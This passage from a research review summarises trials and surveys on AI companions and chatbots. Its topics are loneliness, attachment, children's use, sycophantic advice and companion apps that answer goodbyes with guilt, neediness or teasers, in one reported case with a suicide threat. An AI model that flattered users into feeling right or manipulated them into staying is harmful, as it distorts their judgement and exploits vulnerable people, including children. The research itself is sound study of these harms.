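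Giving the AI memory did not make people find it more likeable, engaging or helpful. It also had mostly null effects on attachment, although the researchers report that it improved some markers of the relationship. People whose AI had memory saw it as slightly more of a friend and less of a tool, a shift of 3 points, compared with the 14 points that warmth produced on the same question. Memory had no effect on emotional or social health.

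Warmth may partly explain why people felt their AI remembered them. Among people whose AI had no memory, the warm versions were rated 13 points more personalised than the cold ones.

This is useful evidence that limiting memory would not by itself prevent attachment, at least in the first month. It is weaker evidence about long relationships, because twenty or so chats of five to ten minutes total three and a half hours at most. Owen and Iris exceed that in two evenings. The trial also tested what people gain when an AI remembers them, and they might be affected quite differently if a companion lost its memory after a year.

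### Voice, text and heavy use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

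Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on these outcomes. The March 2025 version of their paper reported some effects, which people still quote, but the revised abstract supersedes it.

Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation, because researchers randomly assigned how people talked to the chatbot but not for how long. A break-up in the second week, for example, could make someone lonelier and also lead them to use the chatbot more. To find out whether long chats add to loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to chat for an hour a day and others for ten minutes.

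Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, point out that the trial by Fang and colleagues had no control group. Comparing the groups with each other therefore could not show whether the chatbot had made all of them lonelier, or less lonely, by the same amount. The lack of differences between the groups also does not really contradict the small disadvantage of emotional topics in Kirk's trial. With roughly 330 people per type of conversation, Fang and colleagues would probably have missed an effect of that size.

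### Trials that measured loneliness

Julian De Freitas and three colleagues report the most favourable results in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). They measured people's loneliness before and after a single session with an AI companion, and then over seven days in comparison with a control condition. Each session relieved loneliness, but the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

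People who rate their loneliness before and after talking to a companion can guess what the researchers hope to see, so the team repeated the experiment and asked about loneliness only afterwards. They also tested whether feeling heard explained the relief by comparing the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a simpler chatbot that could do only basic tasks. Given these sensible precautions, there is little reason to doubt the short-term effect.

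*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a University of British Columbia news report, describes Dunn's trial of 296 first-semester students, who each did an assigned activity for two weeks. Texting a fellow student eased loneliness, but a supportive chatbot did no better than a journal. According to the abstract of *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, the researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out a favourable comparison afterwards.

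The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, said the team had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the peer. She also told the news site 404 Media that people do report feeling better when researchers ask them right after a chat. Her team's results are compatible with those of De Freitas and his colleagues, since a student can feel less lonely after each chat but be no less lonely in general two weeks later.

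Guingrich and Graziano asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the game players did, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial.

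With fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial like this can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. Its null result therefore rules out little besides a large change in the average user. Kirk and colleagues' larger trial could rule out all but a very small effect of warmth on emotional health.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. But how humanlike it seemed to them was not randomly assigned, so people who enjoy Replika may be more likely both to see it as humanlike and to feel that it has helped them.

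Guingrich and Graziano also checked who had kept up the activity four weeks after the trial. De Freitas notes in his review that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companions quickly become a habit for whoever tries them. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion themselves, because researchers paid these participants to talk to Replika. Wordle is also a demanding comparison, because its new puzzle each day gives people a reason to come back.

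A smaller five-week study, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, encouraged 89 people to use assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot for social and emotional conversations, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. Guingrich and Graziano cite it as further evidence against unusual attachment or addiction. The paper describes the study as exploratory, and with so few people it had little chance of detecting a problem that affects one user in fifty.

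### Three weeks of flattery

Using a chatbot might change how people see their friends even if it doesn't change how lonely they feel. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,400 US adults for a three-week trial and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

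By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral AI, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They spent as much time with other people as before, but the sycophantic AI seems to have made that time less satisfying.

Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because people compared the AI with other people. Those with the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI the gap was 0.13 points, and this difference statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible but less certain than the drop itself, because the trial controlled which type of AI people used but not how understood they felt.

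The effect is small, and the researchers had labelled the satisfaction measure exploratory before the trial began. The flattering AI had no detectable effect on how much people felt understood by others, and its users' emotional well-being did not differ from that of people who used the neutral or challenging AI. The main finding concerns flattery rather than chatbots in general, because the comparison group also used a chatbot.

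In Ibrahim's trial, participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI over the weeks, even though it kept no record of earlier chats. In Kirk's trial, this feeling declined. The topics and the type of AI may explain the difference, since all of Ibrahim's participants brought personal dilemmas to the AI, while half of Kirk's participants debated policy.

### Taking the chatbot away

Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it, blocking AI assistants for either two weeks or a day. The two-week group was still slightly less lonely (by 0.16 standard deviations) two weeks after the block ended. Mood and general well-being did not change.

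Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the size of the drop did not depend on how many minutes a day they had been using it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over the years, so removing it changes more. If so, trials that give newcomers a chatbot for a month will underestimate its effects on established users. Long-standing users may also differ from newer ones in other ways, because people chose when to sign up.

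This trial has weaknesses that the others mostly avoid. Participants knew they had given something up for two weeks, and some may have expected to feel better for it. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the main study, but only 74% of the one-day group did. If the people who dropped out of the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the gap between the groups would look larger than it was. The researchers adjusted for dropout and got similar results, but they could adjust only for what they knew about the people who left.

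The follow-up also gives a reason to be cautious about self-reports. Two weeks after the block, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Length | What people did | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 7 days | Used an AI companion | Control condition | Relief after each session, no build-up |
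| UBC | 2 weeks | Chatted with a supportive AI | Texting a peer, or a journal | Peer reduced loneliness, AI did not |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Chatted with Replika | Word games | No difference in loneliness |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Asked a flattering AI for advice | Neutral AI | Less satisfaction with social life |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Chatted with a warm AI | Cold AI | More attachment, no health benefit |
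| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Used voice or text | Each other | No significant differences |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Gave up AI assistants | Giving them up for a day | Slightly less loneliness |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the trials compared chatbots with different alternatives. The same chatbot could be more helpful than doing nothing, no better than keeping a journal, and less helpful than talking to another student. Which comparison matters depends on what the user would otherwise be doing.

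The choice of outcome explains much of the remaining difference between results. Kirk and colleagues measured both outcomes in the same people and found that momentary mood improved but lasting health did not. The results from De Freitas's single sessions and Li's two weeks differ in much the same way. Researchers will tend to report benefits if they ask about the last ten minutes, and no effect or a small harm if they ask about the last month.

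Trial length matters because the effects change direction or size over time. After one session, Kirk's warm AI had a large lead in appeal and no attachment had been recorded, but after four more weeks the lead was small and people were sad to lose the AI. These trials don't show how the effects develop by the sixth month. Longer studies, such as the year-long follow-up of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions*, observe people who chose their own level of use.

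The daily chats were also short. Kirk's participants chatted for five to ten minutes a day, while Character.AI's chief executive reported that its users averaged about two hours. Because the researchers limited the time, they could not observe the behaviour that would worry a clinician most, being unable to stop and staying up until four in the morning.

Finally, most participants were not especially vulnerable. They came largely from online panels of people who do paid studies, or from a university. If a chatbot made 5% of its users worse by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.025 standard deviations, too small for even Kirk's trial to detect. A benefit confined to very isolated people would be just as easy to miss. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery did not have stronger effects on people with weak social networks, but few people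 in such a sample are likely to be in crisis.

Trials also protect their participants in ways that companies may not. Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a button to stop a session and report harm, monitored their welfare throughout, and explained the risks of AI relationships at the end. These precautions are necessary, but they make a trial safer than the product it is meant to represent.

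The effects on patients in treatment need separate study. Kirk and colleagues limit their conclusions to general-purpose AI that people use for emotional support, as distinct from chatbots built for therapy, such as the one Heinz and colleagues tested in a 2025 randomised trial. Evidence that a therapy chatbot relieves depression would not show that a romantic companion is good for a depressed user. The effects on children also remain uncertain, because the trials in the table recruited adults and university students. A 13-year-old may form attachments more readily than a paid adult volunteer, or may tire of the chatbot sooner.

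## Short experiments on flattery and on chatbots that resist goodbyes

The month-long trials mostly recorded how people said they felt. Shorter experiments, many lasting a single session, have looked more closely at what people do, or say they will do, after talking to a chatbot. Most concern chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel or discourage the user from ending the conversation.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

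*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of 11 language models with those of people. On average, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

Human advisers endorsed the person asking in 39% of 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The models' rate was reported as 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points and would put it at about 87%. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models' responses found the poster not at fault in 51% of them. The models also approved of 47% of harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature.

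The rates for ordinary requests and harmful acts count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave a clear verdict on 885 of the 3,027 ordinary requests, so the 87% is a share of clear verdicts, not of all replies. The forum figure is easier to interpret because the researchers made the models choose one of two verdicts.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a similar test on newer models. They put the same disputes to each model through its consumer app and through the API sold to developers. ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic 82% of the time in the app and 64% through the API. The rates were 64% and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 57% and 47% for Gemini 3 Flash. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less sycophantic in its app, at 61% against 68% through the API.

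These figures aren't comparable with the 51% from the forum posts, because Klem and Peters also counted softened criticism, which may just be tact. Their strictest measure was whether a model told each side of the same dispute that they were not at fault. ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in its app than through developer access. DeepSeek did it less often in its app, in 43% of disputes compared with 82% through developer access. Most researchers test models through developer access, so they may underestimate how much some products flatter the public.

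Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

### Feeling in the right

Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects users by asking 800 US adults to recall a real conflict, such as one in which they had excluded someone, and discuss it for eight turns with one of two chatbots. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

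People who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The repair score combined willingness to apologise, to make things better and to change their own behaviour. Yet they trusted their chatbot 8–9% more than the other group did, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

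The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. In two such experiments, with 1,605 participants in total, a flattering reply raised people's sense of being in the right by 2.0 and 1.5 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.5 and 1.0 points. Participants also wrote a message to the other person, which is closer to real conduct than a rating. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. One possible reason is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

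Being less willing to apologise isn't always a mistake. Forum readers had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, and some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

### The missing neutral chatbot

Suppose Owen has missed his sister's birthday dinner. One chatbot tells him that he needed the rest, and another tells him that he let her down. He will probably feel more in the right after the first conversation, but the difference doesn't show whether the first chatbot made him feel more justified or the second made him feel less so.

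Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a neutral chatbot, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, a neutral chatbot might have left people nearly as sure of themselves as the agreeable one did, and much of the gap between the agreeable and critical chatbots would come from the criticism. The gap would still matter to someone who would otherwise have asked a candid friend.

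Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral chatbot in a single-session experiment with 1,099 people. The sycophantic version did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different things, so this isn't a failed replication, but it gives reason to doubt that flattery alone explains the effect.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbots with no chatbot. Their 1,510 US participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, many for real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to their final choice. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning.

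Using a chatbot brought people who started on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. If flattery pushes people further the way they already lean, they should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it did not leave them detectably further apart than having no chatbot.

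Some of the decisions affected other people, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or whether to contribute to a shared fund. The results for these moral decisions did not differ significantly from the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbots helped by supplying information, including some counterarguments, while users took the flattery into account. People did not necessarily become kinder, because the gap also narrows if generous people give less. A $3 decision about a stranger involves much less pride than a quarrel with a sister. The experiment is good evidence that flattering advice doesn't always make people more extreme, but weaker evidence about personal conflicts.

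How much flattery people want is also less clear than Cheng's results suggest. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people like flattery only up to a point, much as Kirk and colleagues found with warmth.

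### Warnings lower trust but do not change minds

In one of the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery swayed both groups about equally.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, reused the live conversation about a real conflict. All 2,610 participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot, but the researchers varied the banner above the chat. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Stronger banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to return to it. They did not detectably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

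The experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even so, such a label seems unlikely to undo much of the influence. It might still help indirectly if people who trust a chatbot less also use it less.

### Turning to other people afterwards

Flattery might also affect whether people talk to friends about a problem. In another single-session experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (by 0.26).

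Both effects are small and concern participants' expectations. Nobody checked whether participants later rang the friend they had named. They may still have done so, since flattery did not reduce time with other people in the same team's three-week trial. Dunn's rehearsal experiment suggested the opposite effect, but her participants were preparing for a particular conversation, whereas Ibrahim's had only received sympathy.

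None of these experiments measured whether people went to a doctor or counsellor, which matters more for someone who is depressed or suicidal.

### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 23% of conversations with an older chatbot, Cleverbot, and in about 12% with two newer ones. In the longest conversations, the share exceeded half. A farewell lets the software detect that a user is about to leave and respond before they do.

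The researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six companion apps. They call these "real farewells" in their abstract, but only the apps' replies were real. GPT-4o wrote the simulated user's side of a short chat, and the goodbye came from a prepared list.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one tactic the researchers class as emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, produced no such replies.

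The five apps answered about 13% of all goodbyes by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, 8% by appealing to the companion's need or hurt, and 6% by hinting that the user would miss something. In other replies, the companion demanded an answer, described holding the user back, or carried on as if the user had said nothing. The most common tactic is also the mildest, since a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone.

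The audit can't show that companies intended these replies. Users write many of the characters, and a model playing a devoted partner might produce a clingy reply without any instruction to keep people online. But Flourish's result suggests a company can avoid such replies.

### Staying without enjoying it

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

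After a neutral reply, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. All five manipulative messages kept them longer, and the most effective was a teaser in which Jessie mentioned having one more thing to say before they left. People who got the teaser stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, compared with 0.2 after a neutral reply. The researchers' headline figure of a 14-fold increase can only refer to messages, because time rose about sixfold. The teaser added less than a minute and a half, but a regular user could face such a message every night.

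In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, but expected enjoyment stayed at about 57, so people did not stay because they expected to enjoy the chat more. The teaser worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

Why a user stays matters because companies often treat time in an app as a sign that people value it. If Owen says he is going to bed and Iris hints at a secret, he may stay to hear it even though he would rather be asleep. The company would record the same extra minutes if he had stayed because he enjoyed the conversation. Staying for the secret resembles wanting without liking, although a minute of curiosity is much weaker than a craving.

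Some of the other messages made people angry. Anger partly explained why they sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer, so many probably replied angrily and left. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message. In 75% of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. Some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later.

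Guilt did not explain why people stayed, but they had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. It may matter more in a long relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) includes an account of one in which the AI companion threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

### What the tactics cost the companies

De Freitas and colleagues then showed 1,137 other people a single exchange from a fictional companion app and asked whether they would stop using it. The researchers did not measure trust directly. The table combines these answers with results from the audit and the experiment with Jessie.

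| Reply to a goodbye | Share of goodbyes in the audit | Time people stayed | Messages they sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 6% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 5% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 7% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 13% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
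| Appeals to the companion's need or hurt | 8% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Needy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to quit, to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued. The teaser did not detectably increase any of these reactions, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply. If these reactions carry over to real apps, customer complaints might push companies to drop the crudest tactics but keep the most effective one.

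This experiment's results call for caution. The neutral reply was rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have hidden a small negative effect of the teaser. Participants were also judging a stranger's companion after one message. Someone attached to a companion might forgive a needy reply or welcome it as a sign of affection, but a teaser may become irritating with repetition.

### What a test of lasting change would need

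Most of these experiments lasted minutes, recruited adults from online panels and asked about intentions. They show that a chatbot can shift a user's judgement through flattery or delay their leaving by resisting a goodbye, but not whether a lonely 15-year-old whose companion tells her every evening that she is right and that it will miss her behaves differently a year later.

A better test would deliberately recruit vulnerable people and follow them for months. Researchers could take people who already use a companion chatbot and randomly give half of them a version that flatters less and says a plain goodbye. This would remove a suspected harm, whereas it would be unethical to add one by assigning a suicidal teenager to a chatbot that resists goodbyes. The study would still need a company's cooperation, close monitoring and, for children, parental consent.

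The researchers would then have to record what people did. They could ask whether participants had made up after a quarrel and check with the other person. They could count days spent with friends and appointments with a doctor or counsellor, and take the hours of use from the app's records. They could check again some months after the trial to see whether any change had lasted.

Such a trial would also have to be large. Suppose 10% of people using the ordinary version stop seeing their friends, compared with 5% of those using the gentler one. By the standard formula, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For an outcome ten times rarer, they would need about 4,700 per group. They would need the same numbers for each population they wanted to draw separate conclusions about, such as children or people with psychosis.

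## Surveys and follow-up studies of people who already use companions

Surveys cover people who chose a companion for themselves, whereas participants in trials use the chatbot they are assigned for as long as researchers ask. In some surveys, researchers question the same people again a year later. Surveys can also show how many people use companions, which trials can't. But surveys alone can't separate the effects of companions from the reasons people choose them.

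### How many people use companions

*Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, conducted in February and early March 2026. Of the 79% who had used an assistant or a companion, 54% had done so for companion-type purposes, or about 43% of all the children surveyed. The table also gives other answers as percentages of all the children surveyed.

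| What counts as companionship | Share of all children aged 10 to 17 |
|---|---|
| Any use of an assistant or companion | 79% |
| Any personal or social use, including health advice | 43% |
| Chatting about feelings or challenges | 17% |
| Hanging out or chatting about interests | 13% |
| Ever using a product marketed as a companion | 8% |
| Using such a product in the past four weeks | 4% |
| Using a chatbot for company or to feel less lonely | 4% |

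Excluding the first row, the same questionnaire therefore gives figures from 4% to 43%, depending on the measure. The narrow measures also don't identify the same children. Only 45% of those who had used a companion app reported a personal use for it, such as role play or talking about their feelings. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some children were reluctant to report such uses, or that the survey did not list everything children do with these apps.

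Differences in how surveys define a companion probably also explain most of the gap between Australia and the United States. *Living with AI Companions* cites a nationally representative 2025 survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media, in which roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion. The Australian figure for 13- to 17-year-olds was 10%. Use of dedicated companion apps such as Replika is unlikely to be seven times as high among American teenagers. Since 87% of Australian teenagers had used an assistant, a definition that included assistants used for personal conversation could easily produce a figure like the American one.

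Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reported in November in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that children were more likely than adults to use chatbots. According to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, 81% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the past six months, compared with 64% of adults, and 35% of the children who used chatbots did so daily. Only 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to.

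Another Ofcom survey produced a higher figure. According to the technology news site DIGIT, 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds used AI, and 11% had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". If that 11% is a share of all children, about one in five AI users had done so, twice the November figure. The mention of friendship may have prompted more children to say yes.

Fewer figures exist for adults. Ofcom found earlier in 2026 that 54% of UK adults used AI tools, and the broadcasting trade outlet IBC reports that about 12% of those users used them for conversation. That is 6–7% of all UK adults, though they were not necessarily using the tools as companions.

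The narrower figures are more useful for studying dependence. Even 4% of Australia's 2.5 million children in this age group is about 100,000, so harm to a small share of them would matter.

### Which children use them

Companion use was more common among children who may be vulnerable. Among children with a diagnosed mental health condition, 17% had used a companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability. Among teenagers, 27% of those who were gay, bisexual, otherwise sexually diverse or unsure of their sexuality had used one, compared with 8% of those who were straight.

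Both groups were small, with 150 children who had a diagnosis and 96 sexually diverse teenagers. Even if these had been random samples, the true figures could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly 11% to 23% for the first group and 18% to 36% for the second. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

Children with a diagnosis made up about 8% of the sample but, by a rough calculation, one in six of the companion users. Most of the children using companions had no diagnosis, so a company that protected only users who disclosed a mental health condition would miss most of its young users, including any whose condition nobody had yet noticed.

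The survey can't show whether distress came before companion use. Herbert and colleagues suggest that some sexually diverse teenagers turn to companions because they know few people like themselves offline. Children with a diagnosis were also more likely to seek help from chatbots of any kind. Among children with a diagnosis who used an assistant or companion, 39% had asked for advice about mental health and 35% had talked about their feelings, compared with 20% and 22% of all child users. These findings are consistent with the Chinese study in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but they would also be consistent with chatbots harming the children who use them.

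Only 43% of parents whose child had used a companion knew about it, compared with 85% of parents whose child had used an assistant. eSafety recruited the children through their parents, so a child who was hiding an app from a parent may not have wanted to admit using it in the questionnaire. The 8% could therefore be too low.

The families also came from an online panel of people who had agreed to take surveys. The researchers matched them to the population on age, gender, location and other characteristics, but could not match them on how much they liked new technology or how closely they supervised their children.

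### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions*, by researchers at Stanford and three other universities, surveyed the same Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, so it can show changes in use that a single survey can't. The first survey included 1,182 US adults who had used the service for more than a month and talked to at least three of its characters. The follow-up had 439 participants. The median age at the start was 27, half had used Character.AI for more than a year, and 59% were in a romantic relationship.

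The researchers measured three sides of people's engagement:

- **Intensity** combined daily chat time with statements such as feeling out of touch after a while without the characters. It also counted how many chatbots people felt at ease discussing private matters with.
- **Companionship use** came from people's stated purposes and, separately, from the words they chose to describe their relationship with the characters.
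- **Self-disclosure** measured how easily people felt they could be open and personal with a chatbot.

Well-being was the average of six ratings: life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. At the follow-up only, people also said how much time they spent each day with others in person, on a six-step scale from under ten minutes to over three hours.

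People who used Character.AI more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later as well, and they reported more companionship use and self-disclosure than others. Among the 331 people who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This is some evidence that people can come to use chatbots for companionship after starting for another reason.

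A quarter of the participants who returned for the follow-up had stopped using chatbots, which counts against the idea that most people find companions hard to give up. Heavier users were more likely to continue, and the odds of continuing nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. But people who had started using chatbots mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than anyone else.

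### How small the link to well-being is

The researchers explain lower well-being mainly by displacement, and they estimated the strength of each step in standard deviations.

People whose intensity at follow-up was one standard deviation higher scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on time with others. People who scored one standard deviation higher on time with others had well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives the indirect link from chatbot use to well-being:

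−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

That is about a fortieth of a standard deviation. The standard deviation of well-being scores in this sample was roughly 1.4 points on the seven-point scale, so the difference is about three hundredths of a point. If Owen were one standard deviation higher in intensity than an otherwise identical user, nobody who knew them both could notice the difference in well-being.

The other two measures give almost the same answer:

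| Engagement at follow-up | Link to time with others | Link from time with others to well-being | Indirect link | Remaining direct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.024 | −0.06 |
| Companionship, from people's descriptions | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.021 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.023 | −0.05 |

Lower in-person contact seems to explain less than half of the association with well-being, although according to the abstract it "mainly explained" it. Contact accounts for about 30% of the total, because each remaining direct link is more than twice as large as the indirect one, though none of these direct links is statistically significant. Among people who were still using chatbots, contact accounts for under a fifth of the link between intensity of use and well-being, and the direct link is significant.

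A small average effect could still hide a large effect on a few people, as in the trials. The study also measured time with others using a single rough question, which usually makes a link look weaker than it is. But the study does not support the idea that companion use has an important effect on the typical adult's well-being by reducing contact with people.

### Whether the use came first

The retention rate was 37%, mainly because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the site through which the researchers had recruited them. Of the roughly 480 who were still active, more than nine in ten took part.

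People who returned for the second survey had used Character.AI less intensively at the start and had lower well-being than those who did not, so the follow-up underrepresents the heaviest users. The researchers adjusted for each person's estimated likelihood of returning, but this helps only to the extent that they had measured whatever made people leave. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this is not evidence that Character.AI made people unhappy, because less happy people were more likely to return.

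Baseline use is a better test of cause, since later unhappiness can't have produced it. After accounting for use at follow-up, the researchers found no detectable direct link between baseline intensity and well-being a year later (−0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). Early use could still do harm by leading to continued use, as the researchers propose. They did find a small indirect link of this kind for intensity (−0.03). For companionship, the indirect link was significant when they used people's descriptions but not when they used people's stated purposes.

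The evidence for the proposed harm therefore depends on the link between current use and current well-being, both measured in the same survey. Suppose someone loses her job in the tenth month. Without colleagues she sees fewer people, feels worse, and spends her afternoons talking to Character.AI. She would fit the researchers' model even if the chatbot had done her no harm, or had helped her a little.

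The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start, which accounts for people who were already unhappy, but not for anything that happened during the year. They did not ask at the start how much time people spent with others, so the study can't show that anyone's contact fell.

It is still plausible that companions displace contact with people. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants saw others a little more, and Folk and Dunn's year-long survey found signs of influence in both directions. *Living with AI Companions* reports the same pattern among people who use a companion app by choice. A third survey, with contact measured every time, would show whether users withdrew from people before they felt worse.

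### Two weeks of moods

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's moods several times a day, which can show daily changes that surveys a year apart miss. The study recruited 102 adults in Australia who had already used role-play companions and gave them a research platform with 500 characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI. Participants chatted for about ten minutes a day for a week, then went a week without the platform.

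They reported their mood three times a day by choosing an emoji. They also completed the PHQ-8, a standard eight-question measure of depression symptoms, at the start, after one week and after two weeks. The researchers used people's initial scores for depression, loneliness and social anxiety to sort them into four groups: 57 people in a "healthy" group, 12 with mainly social anxiety, 10 with "mild distress", and 23 who scored high on all three measures.

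Together, the three vulnerable groups made up 45 of the 102 participants, or 44%. Deng and colleagues at one point write of "nearly 44% of vulnerable users" having lower and less stable moods, but 44% is the share of all participants who were classed as vulnerable, not the share of vulnerable users who got worse. The figure is also a poor guide to how common vulnerability is among companion users generally, because the participants were volunteers and the study excluded people with serious mental health conditions or in psychiatric treatment.

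Moods improved during the daily chats in all four groups, although the trend was not significant in the anxious group. This agrees with De Freitas's experiments, in which a session with a companion brought short-term relief.

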